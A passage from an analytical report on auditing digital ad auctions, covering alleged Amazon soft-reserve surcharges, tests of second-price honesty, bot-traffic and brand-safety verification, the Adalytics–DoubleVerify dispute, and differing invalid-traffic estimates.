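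Amazon also says that from 2019 to 2024 the average cost of a click on Sponsored Products search ads stayed flat after inflation, while the average winning bid fell by 50%. If both averages cover the same clicks, winners were paying at least twice as large a share of their bids in 2024 as in 2019. One would expect this if the soft reserve was closing the gap between price and bid, so the two figures together are less reassuring than either is alone.

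Amazon's explanation fits this reading. The company says that as it gave relevance more weight, lower bids began to win and premium placements sold below their market value, so it introduced soft reserves. Without the reserves, prices would presumably have fallen. A seller is entitled to charge more for a valuable placement, but the dispute is over whether advertisers knew that Amazon was doing so.

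Finally, Amazon argues that relevance weighting helped buyers. It says that about 92% of the Sponsored Products ads it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid, and that the share of individual advertisers' clicks that led to a sale rose by more than 24% from 2021 to 2025. It also says that advertisers saved over $8 billion in those years compared with an auction that ranked by bid alone. The plaintiffs, as PPC Land notes, instead compare the price charged with the price that the same auction had already produced. Both calculations could be right, but Amazon could have ranked ads by relevance and still charged the second price, so the $8 billion doesn't offset a surcharge that the ranking didn't require.

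### How often the price equals the bid

The simplest test is to count the clicks on which the advertiser paid exactly what it bid. In an honest second-price auction, this happens only when the price to beat is within about a cent of the winning bid, which will occur now and then but not on 80% of clicks. If a share $q$ of clicks costs exactly the bid, an advertiser that checks $3/q$ clicks has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one such click. That is about four clicks at a rate of 80% and 75 at 4%. Ruling out coincidence takes more clicks, especially at the lower rate.

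Amazon's advertisers mostly didn't have the data for this test. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales* (2026) alleges that they couldn't discover the surcharges because Amazon controlled and limited what they saw. Invoices don't list individual clicks, and reports give averages by keyword. An average of 95 cents on a $1 bid could mean every click cost 95 cents, or half cost $1 and half 90 cents.

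An advertiser can get around this in two ways. First, no click can cost more than the bid, so if the average equals the bid, every click cost the full bid. Second, an average over one click is that click's price. Amazon says its Marketing Stream service sends advertisers hourly data by keyword and placement. A rarely searched keyword will often get exactly one click in an hour, so if the hourly figures are as detailed as Amazon says, the advertiser can read off the price of that click.

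The advertiser also has to know its bid, which is hard when the platform's software adjusts it. Amazon's automatic strategies can raise some bids by up to 900%. In a 2020 document quoted by PPC Land, the head of Sponsored Products auctions wrote that with such adjustments an advertiser "doesn't even know what bid is being entered". So the advertiser would have to run the test in campaigns with the adjustments switched off, and assume that the same price rule applies when they are on.

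A slightly better version uses unusual bids. The advertiser randomly assigns each keyword a bid of 73 or 71 cents and swaps the bids every few days. If single-click prices cluster at exactly 73 and 71 cents and change with the bids, a real competitor is very unlikely to be the cause. Randomising also counters the alleged use of busy days as cover, because Prime Day raises demand for both groups of keywords at once.

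This test would probably have caught the alleged practice in 2022 or 2024, but detecting it in 2020 would have been difficult. The test also can't detect a soft reserve that is below the bid. In the training example, a soft reserve of 70 cents produces a price of 70 cents whether the seller bids 75 cents or 80. A real competitor's bid of 70 cents would produce the same price, so an advertiser can't distinguish the two from its own prices alone.

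### Whether the price falls when only one's own bid falls

In an honest second-price auction for a single ad slot, an advertiser's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays when it wins. If the average price falls after the advertiser lowers its bid, that doesn't show the auction was overcharging, because the average also falls in an honest auction as the lower bid loses the most expensive clicks. In the market above, cutting the bid from $1 to 80 cents reduces the average price from 50 cents to 40.

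The money saved per lost click is a better measure. Let $x$ be the number of clicks and $C$ the total cost, with subscript 1 for the higher bid and 2 for the lower. If the auction is incentive compatible, then

$$b_2\,(x_1 - x_2) \;\le\; C_1 - C_2 \;\le\; b_1\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

Each click lost by lowering the bid must have cost an amount between the two bids, and the price of the remaining clicks should not change. In the honest market, the cut loses 20 clicks and saves $18, or 90 cents per lost click. If winners pay their own bids, the cost drops from $100 to $64, a saving of $1.80 per lost click. No click could have cost that much, so the remaining clicks must also have become cheaper.

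This test needs only clicks and spend at two bid levels, which every advertiser gets, but it is not very sensitive. In the example, it easily detects the 80% rule (the saving is $1.62 per lost click) but misses any rule under which winners pay their own bid on less than about 11% of clicks. A smaller cut in the bid would lower that threshold, but the difference to measure would also be smaller.

The seller might also use today's bids to set tomorrow's reserve price. Lahaie, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2018) treat this as a separate question in *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*. An auction can follow second-price rules every time and still leave advertisers worse off for bidding high, if high bids raise later reserve prices. Their test systematically changes the advertiser's bids on part of the traffic and compares the prices that follow. They found that several natural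 ways of running such a test don't work.

An advertiser testing whether its bids raise the reserve price can be misled if it adds the same amount to every bid. Suppose half of its bids are $1 and half are $2.20, and the seller picks the reserve that earns the most from them. A reserve of $1 earns $1 per auction on average and a reserve of $2.20 earns $1.10, so the seller chooses $2.20. If the advertiser adds 30 cents to every bid, a reserve of $1.30 earns $1.30 and a reserve of $2.50 earns $1.25, so the seller chooses $1.30. The reserve has fallen even though every bid rose, and the advertiser could easily conclude that its bids don't push up the reserve. Multiplying every bid by the same factor avoids this problem because the best reserve rises by that factor too.

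Another flawed design is to randomly assign individual auctions to high or low bids. If the seller sets one reserve per website, both groups of auctions on a site face the same reserve, and the test shows no difference however much the seller uses past bids. The advertiser has to vary its bids by the same unit the seller uses to set reserves, and it usually has to guess what that unit is. On Amazon, keywords would be a reasonable first guess, and a test across them could show whether an advertiser's past bids affect its soft reserves.

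### How much an advertiser gains by shading

These tests give a yes or no. Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019), in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, measure how far an auction is from rewarding truthful bids. If $x(b)$ and $C(b)$ are the expected clicks and cost at bid $b$, the regret for an advertiser that values a click at $v$ is

$$R(v) = \max_b\,\big[v\,x(b) - C(b)\big] - \big[v\,x(v) - C(v)\big].$$

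This is the extra profit from the best possible bid over a truthful one. Unlike the regret in earlier sections, it measures a fault in the auction, not in the agent. In the table above, it is the last column minus the second, which is zero for the second-price rule, $25 a day for the first-price rule and about $18 a day for the 80% rule.

The tester doesn't need to see inside the auction, but it has to try different bids, and each one costs money. Feng and colleagues treat this as a learning problem. Their algorithm splits each round's auctions among a set of bids and keeps an optimistic estimate of the profit from each bid. It then concentrates on bids that could still be the best, so it spends little on clearly bad ones. The test takes longer with more candidate bids and less time with more auctions. An advertiser knows its own $v$, but a DSP's clients have many different values, so the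 DSP would want the largest regret over all of them, which takes more data to estimate.

An advertiser on Amazon could run such a test from ordinary totals, but the auction Amazon described would have failed it even without a surcharge. Amazon described a generalized second-price auction, which, like Bing's, sells several positions on a page and charges each winner just enough to keep its position. Suppose the top position gets 100 clicks a day and the next gets 80. An advertiser values each click at $1, and its two competitors, whose ads are equally relevant, bid 90 and 50 cents. If the advertiser bids $1, it takes the top position, pays 90 cents a click and makes $10 a day. If it bids 80 cents, it takes the second position, pays 50 cents a click and makes $40 a day.

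Positive regret is therefore not evidence that Amazon broke its own rule. Neither is a positive saving per lost click, which is $2.50 in this example even though the auction is honest. An auditor could compare the regret with what an honest auction would have produced, but would need the competitors' bids and relevance scores to do so. A sudden jump in regret would be suspicious, but a change in competition could also cause one.

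Counting prices that equal the bid is cruder than either of the other methods, but it is more useful for testing for the alleged surcharge because it checks the specific promise Amazon made. An auditor with log-level data from inside Amazon wouldn't need any of these tests. According to the plaintiffs, Amazon calculates the announced price before replacing it, so the auditor could subtract that price from the one Amazon charged.

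### Auctions in which the seller gains nothing by cheating

William Vickrey, the economist who developed the theory of second-price auctions, warned in 1961 that a seller could raise the price with a fake bid. He recommended showing the winner the second-highest bid. According to PPC Land's report on the complaint, Amazon does not show advertisers this bid, and one of its scientists described the soft reserve as "an invented auction participant".

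Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, formalise Vickrey's worry. They assume that each bidder deals privately with the auctioneer and sees only its own side of the sale. The auctioneer may break the rules as long as everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, meaning that some behaviour by the other bidders could have produced it under the announced rules. An auction is credible if the auctioneer can't earn more by cheating this way than by following the rules.

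A sealed second-price auction isn't credible. If the bids are $5 and $4, the winner should pay $4, but the seller can charge it $4.99 and the winner can't disprove that somebody else bid that much. A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows it owes its own bid, so the seller can't claim more.

An ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left, can be credible because a seller who pretends to have another bidder risks losing the sale. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between zero and $10, the seller has set the best reserve for that case, $5, and one bidder drops out at $6. The seller could pretend that this bidder was still in and push the price to $7. But the remaining bidder's value is between $6 and $10, so there is a one-in-four chance that it drops out too, leaving the seller with nothing. The bluff earns $5.25 on average, less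 than the $6 the seller would get by stopping.

Akbarpour and Li show that the seller has to give something up. Under standard assumptions about bidders, a revenue-maximising auction can have any two of three properties: everybody bids once and at the same time, truthful bidding is always best, and the auction is credible. The second-price auction has the first two, the first-price auction the first and third, and the ascending auction the last two. Ad auctions run while a page loads, which leaves little time for rounds of bidding, so in practice the choice is mostly between first-price and second-price. (Cryptographic commitments offer a way around the trilemma by changing what the bidders can check.)

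Credibility also depends on what the seller can do outside the formal rules. In the ascending auction, suppose the seller could go back to a bidder that had dropped out at $7 and offer it the item for $6. The bluff would then earn $6.75 on average, and cheating would pay, at least until bidders learned to drop out early and wait for the second offer. A side deal can also defeat Vickrey's remedy, because the winner would still see a real bid from a real company. The seller could tell the $4 bidder what the winner had bid, ask it to bid $4.90 instead, and share the extra 90 cents with it.

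Over many clicks, an advertiser can count how often the price exactly matches its bid. One $5 charge on a $5 bid may have an innocent explanation, but a match on 80% of several thousand clicks does not. A careful seller would avoid that pattern by setting its invented bid a few cents below the winner's and varying the gap. Prices would still follow the advertiser's bid, so the advertiser could detect the practice by changing its bid, though this takes more effort than counting matches.

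Repeated first-price auctions also give the seller a way to cheat. Google's exchange tells buyers the lowest bid that would have won, to help them shade their bids. If a seller overstated that number, buyers would bid more next time, even though each sale would still follow the announced rule. A buyer can check by sometimes bidding a little below the reported figure. If the buyer keeps winning at about the same rate, either competition has weakened or the reports are too high.

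On a closed-loop platform, the seller's own agent may be choosing the bid, so even a perfectly credible auction doesn't fully protect the advertiser. In the first-price version of the market at the start of this section, the best bid is 50 cents. An agent that bids 70 cents buys 70 clicks for $49, and the advertiser makes $21 instead of $25 while the platform collects almost twice as much. The auction would still pass a test of its price rule, because the advertiser paid exactly what its agent bid.

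## Checking for fake traffic and unsuitable placements

A fair auction price doesn't help an advertiser if a bot loaded the ad or the ad appeared beside content the advertiser had ruled out. Advertisers often hire the same companies to check for both problems. DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) are two of the main ones, while HUMAN Security works mostly on bots.

### Filters, tags and outside crawls

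A filter can screen out bots before the DSP bids. The verification firm keeps lists of internet addresses, devices and user agents (the line of text with which a browser identifies itself) that it has linked to bot-like behaviour. When an exchange offers an ad view, the DSP can check the visitor against these lists and decline to bid if there is a match. The Media Rating Council (MRC) is the US body that audits and accredits audience measurement. Its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains that the DSP or the exchange, not the verification firm, decides which details to look up and whether to act on the result. The usual format for bid requests recommends including the visitor's address and user agent but doesn't require them, so a lookup can fail because a field is empty.

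After the bid, the checks are done by a measurement tag, which is code that is delivered with the ad and runs on the visitor's device. The tag can read the user agent directly and check whether the ad reached the screen. The firm then removes invalid views from the count that the advertiser pays for. A tag has access to much more information than a pre-bid filter, but by then the ad has already appeared. A refund makes up for most of the damage when the viewer was a bot, but very little of it when the ad ran beside a terrorist video.

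Outside researchers instead visit pages with their own software, or obtain records of visits by someone else's, and note which ads appear. Their big advantage is that they know for certain who the visitor was. But they can't see the advertiser's invoice or campaign settings, and their visits aren't a random sample of anyone's ad views.

### What counts as invalid

The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) divides invalid traffic by how hard it is to detect. Firms can find general invalid traffic, such as search engine crawlers, traffic from known data centres, and ads delivered at one pixel by one, with lists and simple checks. Sophisticated invalid traffic, which includes hijacked phones, bots posing as people, workers paid to click, and falsified conversions, takes deeper analysis or human investigation. Every accredited measurement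 firm must remove the general kind, but detecting the sophisticated kind is optional and has its own accreditation.

Neither category is the same as fraud. For example, a crawler that archives web pages isn't designed to make money from ads, but an advertiser still shouldn't pay to reach it.

| Scheme | How someone profits | Signs an auditor can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Bots that imitate people | A site or app sells ad views to visitors that don't exist | Data-centre addresses, browsers with no display, many "devices" behaving identically |
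| Falsely declared sites | A seller passes off cheap space as a well-known site or app | A seller number missing from the publisher's own list, or a tag that reports a different address |
| Hidden ads | One slot holds a stack of ads, and each advertiser pays | Ads that load but never appear on screen |
| Fake form submissions | A site looks productive and attracts higher bids, or a middleman collects a fee per lead | Forms completed in two seconds, dead phone numbers, entries in a field that people can't see |

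A single fraud scheme can be large without costing any one advertiser much. Mumbrella's *Doubleverify uncovers Shadowbot fraud scheme impacting mobile and CTV ads* reports a scheme that imitated over 35 million mobile devices and cost advertisers $2.5 million from early 2025, or about seven cents a device.

### Checking who is selling

The industry relies on two public files to guard against falsely declared sites. A publisher posts ads.txt on its website, listing every company allowed to sell its ad space, the seller's account number at each company, and whether the relationship is direct or through a reseller. An exchange posts sellers.json, which names the holders of those accounts. Each bid request can also carry a supply chain object, which records the companies that handled the sale.

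Suppose a bid request offers space on a newspaper's site through account 123 at some exchange. The DSP opens the newspaper's ads.txt and looks for that exchange and account 123. If the line is missing, the newspaper has not authorised the sale. If the line is there and marked as direct, the exchange's sellers.json should list the newspaper's owner as the holder of account 123. A different name means one of the files is wrong or a middleman is posing as the publisher.

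Pixalate (2026), a fraud-detection company, compares these claims with the routes that ad views took. In the first quarter of 2026, it found that sellers had resold 20.8% of authorised web ad space instead of selling it directly for the publisher. Reselling isn't fraud, but each extra company takes a fee and adds a record for the auditor to check.

The files show only who may sell the space. Bot traffic on the real newspaper's site passes the check, because the newspaper did authorise the sale. A direct seller may also offer poor space. The company that Pixalate ranked third in Britain resold nothing, yet Pixalate classed 42% of its traffic as made-for-advertising, which means it came from sites that exist mainly to show ads. An authorised account can also misstate where an ad will run. *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli, 2024) added MRC requirements on mismatched domains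 and on falsified app identifiers in connected TV, because the MRC's audits had identified both as emerging threats.

### How an agent learns to buy fraud

Fake traffic does more harm to an advertiser that uses a bidding agent than to one that buys a fixed list of sites. Both lose the money they spend on bots, but the agent also learns from the bot traffic.

Suppose an advertiser counts a filled-in form as a conversion and its agent buys 1,000 clicks on each of two sites at 60 cents a click. On both sites, 2% of real visitors fill in the form. Site A has only real visitors. Half of the clicks on site B come from bots, and 10% of the bots submit a form.

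| | Forms reported | Real forms | Reported cost per form | Cost per real form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clicks on each site | 80 | 30 | $15 | $40 |
| 2,000 clicks on site B | 120 | 20 | $10 | $60 |

Site B produces 60 forms and site A produces 20, so the agent moves the budget to site B. The reported cost per form falls by a third, but the cost per real prospect rises by half. Site B's owner now earns twice as much and has an incentive to add bots.

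Both TAG's *European Ad Fraud Savings Report* (2025) and MediaPost warn that invalid traffic misleads optimisation in this way, though neither measures how much spending shifts as a result. TAG, the Trustworthy Accountability Group, is an industry body that certifies companies against fraud. Advanced Television's *$63bn lost to IVT across digital advertising in 2025* provides weak supporting evidence from Lunio, which sells protection against invalid clicks. Lunio found that invalid rates were 32% higher in campaigns that collect leads than in online retail. This may be because a form is free to fake, while a fake purchase needs a payment card, but the two kinds of campaign also differ in click prices and in where they run.

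The MRC's standard partly addresses the problem. When a measurement firm identifies a view as sophisticated invalid traffic, it must, where it can, prevent that view from being credited with conversions. But the standard also calls for firms to delay removing such traffic, so that fraudsters can't work out what gave them away. An agent that updates its predictions every hour may learn from a fake conversion well before anyone deletes it. Even if the final invoice is correct, the auditor therefore has to find out whether the conversion was also removed from the agent's training data. An accredited click count isn't enough to establish this, because the agent learns from conversions, and Google's *Description of Methodology* limits the scope of the Google Ads click audit to clicks and invalid clicks.

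The advertiser's best protection is to report a conversion only after someone has confirmed it, for instance by reaching the person on the phone. The agent then learns more slowly and from fewer examples, which is a drawback for a small account. An easier check is to compare, site by site, the share of reported forms that turn out to be real prospects. In the example, that share is 100% on site A and 17% on site B.

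### What a good filter lets through

Take 10,000 clicks, of which 5% come from bots. A filter catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 2% of the people.

| | Bots | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 190 | 640 |
| Passed | 50 | 9,310 | 9,360 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 640 flags, 450 (about 70%) are right. Flags are much less reliable when bots are rare. If only 0.5% of the clicks came from bots, the filter would flag 45 bots and 199 people, so just 18% of its flags would be right. This gives firms a reason to flag cautiously, but the more cautious they are, the more bots they let through.

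Bots make up only 0.5% of the clicks that pass the filter, but they can make up more of what a bidding agent buys because it doesn't choose clicks at random. Suppose people submit a form after 2% of clicks and the remaining bots after 20%, and the budget covers 1,000 clicks. A random purchase would include about five bot clicks and produce 21 forms, 20 of them real. If the 50 bot clicks that passed are concentrated on a few sites that the agent can recognise, it will predict ten times as many conversions per click there and bid accordingly. It could buy all 50 and would then report 29 forms, 19 of them real. Bots would make up 5% of its purchases, the same share as if there were no filter.

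The filter still catches 90% of all bots in this example, but the agent has concentrated its buying on the other 10% because they look most like excellent customers. So an advertiser can't use a verification firm's average detection rate, even if it's accurate, to work out how many bots its own agent is buying.

An auditor can check whether the agent has drifted towards bad traffic by running a small second campaign with flat bids, using the same list of sites and the same filter. If salespeople can reach 80% of the leads from the flat-bid campaign but only 50% of the agent's, the agent has probably drifted. It may instead have found real people with little interest in buying, so someone should read the forms before calling it fraud.

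### Adalytics and the bots that announce themselves

The most disputed recent evidence on filters is Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, published in March 2025. Adalytics sells ad-placement analysis to advertisers. It obtained several years of browsing records from three crawlers that visit websites for harmless purposes:

- HTTP Archive, which records how web pages are built. It declares itself a bot, runs from Google's data centres, and has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013.
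- URLScan, which checks web pages for security threats and often presents itself as an ordinary browser.
- A crawler whose operator asked to stay anonymous, which also poses as a normal browser and visits about seven million sites a month.

Every visitor in these records was a bot, so every ad in them was served to a bot. Adalytics read the code that came with each ad to see which companies had handled the sale. Some ads carried encoded text suggesting that the advertiser was paying for bot avoidance. For example, a US Navy ad on msn.com contained a reference to a charge for DoubleVerify's service. The records included ads from thousands of advertisers, and some of the ads were at least five years old.

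The study also measured how often IAS detected the crawlers. Some publishers run an IAS tool on their pages that classifies each visitor as a bot or a person, and the crawlers had recorded the results. From 2019 to 2024, across more than 1,200 sites, the tool labelled URLScan as valid traffic 77% of the time. It labelled HTTP Archive as valid 16% of the time (17% in the study's summary). It classified some visits both ways. On one page of a Swiss news site, it returned 57 results for a single visit, 40 for a bot and 17 for a person.

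The 16% figure for HTTP Archive is smaller but more damaging, because HTTP Archive identifies itself in its user agent and a lookup in a public list should catch it every time. Missing URLScan is at least understandable, because it is designed not to look like a bot.

#### The firms' replies

DoubleVerify's main objection in *Key Takeaways from DV’s Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report* is that advertisers don't pay for these views, because it removes them from the billable count afterwards. It reviewed 115 examples from Adalytics' study. In 62 it found no sign that its tags were present, and 10 were too old for its records. In the other 43 it had marked the view as invalid after the ad appeared. It also pointed out that over 90% of the examples involved URLScan, which isn't a declared bot, though the study was presented as an analysis of declared bots. By DoubleVerify's count, known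 bots make up less than 1% of programmatic views without its pre-bid filter and less than 0.03% with it.

Integral Ad Science replied that it had flagged HTTP Archive as general invalid traffic and had classed URLScan as either invalid or "reduced value". It said outsiders can't infer its final decisions from the verdicts on a page. It also said its models don't flag an address until it has produced a certain number of views, to avoid flagging real people. This is sensible, but it lets a bot that keeps changing addresses produce some views from each one without being flagged.

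The MRC largely agreed with the firms about the rules. It requires filtering after the ad appears, and it discourages careless blocking before the bid, because blocking a bot shows its operators that it was detected. It added that the IAS publisher tool in the study wasn't accredited, and neither was IAS's pre-bid detection at the time. But the MRC hadn't tested each of the study's examples, and its audits don't cover billing.

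AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* collects possible explanations from more than a dozen people in the trade, including missing user agents, checks on only a sample of traffic, and a reluctance to block people who use VPNs. Outdated address tables could explain why a crawler in an Australian data centre received a Hershey's ad aimed at Wilmington, Delaware. A bot-detection specialist said neither sampling nor deliberate testing explained misses over three years, and called them a detection failure.

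It is still unclear whether advertisers paid. Adalytics says that clients' log files and invoices suggested they had, but that evidence is confidential, and the study's published results use only public data. DoubleVerify's 43 matches come from its own records, which outsiders can't inspect either. An advertiser with log-level data and invoices can find out whether it paid in its own campaigns. Adalytics made no claim about the scale of the problem or who was at fault, and warned readers not to infer either.

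DoubleVerify's answer about refunds deals only with the advertiser's bill. If the bidding agent has counted a bot's visit as a success, a credit on the next invoice won't change the agent's bids.

#### The lawsuit

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in May 2025. Tushnet (2026), in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor*, summarises the ruling of 27 April 2026. A federal court in Maryland let most of the case proceed, including the claims of defamation and false advertising, but dismissed a claim of interference with business relations. The court accepted that most of the disputed statements weren't alleged to be literally false, but found that readers could plausibly take them to mean that DoubleVerify's customers regularly pay for bot views. It also had doubts, noting that DoubleVerify hadn't claimed that any significant number of customers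 go without its pre-bid filter.

At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the study was wrong. Adalytics calls the suit an attempt to shut down criticism of the industry, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*. Shareholders sued DoubleVerify the same month, and the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse listed that case as ongoing in July 2025.

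### Why estimates run from 0.1% to 36%

The lowest current estimate comes from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), the US advertisers' trade body. It examined $175.5 million of spending by 102 marketers in the third quarter of 2026 and found that 0.1% went to invalid traffic, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. Digital Ad Trust Switzerland's *Digital Ad Trust Report* (2026) uses measurements from Swiss publishers. PPC Land reports DoubleVerify's rates for its own clients, and Lunio counts clicks, including accidental ones. The highest figures are from Pixalate (2026), which analysed 103 billion ad views, mostly from open auctions.

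| Source | What it covers | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|
| ANA, in Digiday | Spending by 102 marketers, third quarter of 2026 | 0.1% |
| Digital Ad Trust Switzerland | Swiss publishers, third quarter of 2026 | 0.47% |
| DoubleVerify, in PPC Land | North American desktop and mobile, fraud and sophisticated invalid traffic | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| TAG | European channels with at least one certified company, 2023 | 1% |
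| Lunio | Ad clicks across all channels | 8.51% |
| TAG | European traffic before filtering, 2023 and 2024 | 10.36% |
| Pixalate | Worldwide, fourth quarter of 2025 | 21% (connected TV), 23% (web), 36% (mobile apps) |

Most of these figures can be true together because they describe traffic at different points. TAG's 10.36% is what four verification firms measured before most filters had acted, and its 1% is what remained near the end of the chain. TAG credits the difference to industry standards and estimates the saving at €3.45 billion in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts nearly all social media spending as "protected" on the grounds that the platforms hold TAG certificates, and those platforms might have had little invalid traffic anyway.

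The detection method matters as well. Let $p$ be the true share of bots, $s$ the share of bots that a method catches, and $f$ the share of people it wrongly flags. The share it reports is

$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

A detector that wrongly flags 2% of people will report about 2% bot traffic even if there are no bots. The ANA's 0.1% therefore shows that its detectors almost never flag a real person, but not how many bots they miss. With no false flags, a reported 0.1% means a true rate of 0.11% if the detectors catch 90% of bots, and 1% if they catch 10%. Pixalate's figures could be high because its traffic is worse, because it catches more bots, or because it flags more people by mistake. The MRC has accredited both Pixalate and DoubleVerify for detecting sophisticated invalid traffic, so accreditation evidently doesn't make their numbers comparable.

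In the ANA's sample, 19.1% of spending went to ad views that no verification tag could assess. If those views had TAG's unfiltered invalid traffic rate of 10.36%, they would add invalid traffic worth about 2% of total spending, twenty times the reported 0.1%. The actual rate may well be lower, but the reported figure alone doesn't justify an advertiser's decision to stop checking.

### Classifying pages

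Brand-safety tools label either a whole site or a single page. A site-level label is quick and covers pages that nobody has read yet, but it applies equally to every page on the site. That works for a cooking blog but not for an image host or a forum, where one page may be harmless and the next illegal. A page-level tool analyses the text, and sometimes the pictures, to label each page separately. A page published a minute ago may have no label when the auction runs, so the DSP must use the site's label or guess.

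Advertisers then add lists of blocked sites and words. Word lists are crude. Blocking "shooting" excludes basketball results and film news along with murder reports, and blocking "attack" excludes much of a newspaper's health section.

These tools can miss harmful pages and block acceptable ones. Because harmful pages are rare, wrongful blocks are far more common than misses. Suppose 100 pages in a million are harmful, and a tool catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It blocks 90 harmful pages and 9,999 acceptable ones, and lets 10 harmful ones through. News publishers are hurt most, because their stories are full of the words that trigger these tools. The advertiser also loses out, because its agent can no longer bid for those readers and has to spend the money elsewhere.

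Published safety figures are of little use for measuring either error. A block rate counts neither the harmful pages that got through nor the good pages blocked by mistake. In Switzerland, tools blocked 0.014% of ad deliveries in the third quarter of 2026, down from 0.06% in the second. The rate might have fallen because pages became safer, the tools became more lenient, or advertisers shortened their lists. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *ANA report shows 99% of programmatic ads run in low-risk environments*, the ANA classified 99.1% of views as being in low-risk environments in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, a campaign of 100 million views would still have 900,000 outside them.

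To measure both errors, an auditor can draw random samples of the pages the tool allowed and the pages it blocked, and have people read them without knowing which sample each page came from. The allowed sample has to be very large, while a small blocked sample is enough, because if the tool misses 10 pages in a million, a reader would go through about 100,000 allowed pages to find one. It is better to sample more heavily where trouble is likely, such as sites where anyone can upload, and weight the results accordingly.

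### Placement failures

The most serious recent case involved that sort of site. In January 2025 Adalytics published a study of ads on a website that hosted child sexual abuse material. A letter on the website of Senator Blackburn's office cites the study alongside the MRC's rules for verification firms, which cover illegal sources missing from the industry's own lists. Even without a representative sample, one confirmed placement shows that the controls failed, though it can't show how often they fail.

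More often, ads run on pages that are merely worthless. In July 2026, TAG (2026), the ANA and the technology company Fiducia published an analysis of "AI slop", which they define as mass-produced content, mostly generated by AI, with little human input or value to readers. Using advertisers' data from the first quarter of 2026, they estimated that slop received between 1.3% and 2.4% of programmatic spending on the open web. The share for individual advertisers ranged from 0.11% to 13.84%.

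Slop did better than ordinary sites on the usual quality measures:

| | AI slop | Clean sites |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid traffic | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Ads that were viewable | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| Cost per thousand views that met the quality tests | $7.08 | $6.15 |

An agent rewarded for viewable, bot-free ads would therefore tend to favour slop sites. Their visitors are real and the ads are on screen, but the measures don't cover the rest of the page. A shared template does help distinguish slop sites from clean ones, since about 30% of slop sites are built from one, compared with 1.2% of clean sites. But a template is only a reason for an auditor to investigate further, because if 2% of sites are slop, about two-thirds of the templated sites would still be clean.

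Buying from fewer sites seems to help. In the second quarter of 2026, according to ANA (2026), the better-performing half of advertisers bought on about 19,000 fewer sites and apps than the rest. The weaker half paid less per thousand views ($6.55 against $7.90) but more per thousand views that were measurable, viewable, free of detected fraud and not on made-for-advertising sites ($13.80 against $11.94). An agent told to find the cheapest views would have bought as the weaker half did. The comparison doesn't prove that buying from fewer sites causes better results, since careful advertisers probably do many things differently.

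An advertiser checking its own campaigns starts with the placement report, which lists the sites, apps and channels where its ads ran. A useful report gives the page as well as the site, and the cost and conversions for each. Early placement reports for Google's Performance Max campaigns, in which the agent divides the budget among search, YouTube, display and other channels, counted views but left out cost and conversions. An advertiser can use such a report to find and exclude a site it dislikes, but it can't work out how much it spent there or whether the agent was buying more of it each week. The auditor should also add up the listed views and compare them with the campaign's total, because the worst placements may be among those the report leaves out.

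### When the platform supplies the data

A verification firm's tag collects its own evidence on the open web, but on a closed-loop platform the firm often has to rely on what the platform provides. For example, outside firms check ads on YouTube and Google's video partner sites through Ads Data Hub, which Google runs. When an earlier Adalytics study criticised placements on the partner sites, a Google executive replied that advertisers can "clearly see" where their ads ran and that the MRC audits Google's measurement. Some of the people Digiday interviewed disputed that the choices Google offers are clear.

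A firm in this position can classify every video correctly and still give the wrong overall answer, because it can't tell what is missing from its data. Suppose it receives data on 80% of an advertiser's views and finds 1% of those unsuitable. The unsuitable share of all views is then between 0.8%, if none of the missing views are unsuitable, and 20.8%, if all of them are. A score of "99% safe" is correct only for the views that the platform supplied. The missing views can differ from the supplied ones even if nobody cheats. For instance, data on new uploads may reach the firm late, and moderators have also had the least time to review those videos.

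An auditor can estimate how complete the verification firm's data are by collecting some separately. Volunteers could record the ads they see on their own phones. If they record 50 of the advertiser's ads beside unsuitable videos, and only 30 of those views appear in the data the firm received, the data cover roughly 60% of such cases. The margin of error is wide with so few views (from about 45% to 75%), but the estimate doesn't rely on the platform's own claims. This only works if the platform supplies timestamped records of individual views, and many supply only totals.

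The classifier can also be a problem, because more of these tools now rely on AI models that change without notice. In *MRC Existing Guidance on AI Use in Media Measurement*, the Media Rating Council points to rules that already apply to such tools and says it began work on the gaps in early 2026. Until new rules fill those gaps, an advertiser can keep a fixed set of a few hundred pages with known labels and run it through the tool every month. If the tool's answers for unchanged pages differ from the previous month's, the tool has changed.

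### Who decides what to block

Most advertisers take their block lists from an agency or a verification firm instead of writing them from scratch. The list then limits where the bidding agent may bid. US regulators have become interested in how companies draw up such lists together. In June 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on the condition that the merged company not coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers over their political views. Individual advertisers may still block any site they choose.

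In a related private antitrust suit, the social network X has accused advertisers of organising a boycott. The advertisers were contesting the suit in May 2025, according to ExchangeWire's *Digest* (2025).

The FTC's condition restricts agreements between companies, not the technology, and page-level classification remains lawful. But it gives advertisers another reason to check someone else's exclusion list. An auditor should compare the list in the DSP account with the one the advertiser approved, and ask who added each entry and why. An entry the advertiser never chose is part of the agent's working objective but not its stated one. It may have kept the agent from buying good, cheap ad space for years without appearing in any report, because placement reports list only the sites where the agent bought.

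## Following the money through logs, fees and contracts

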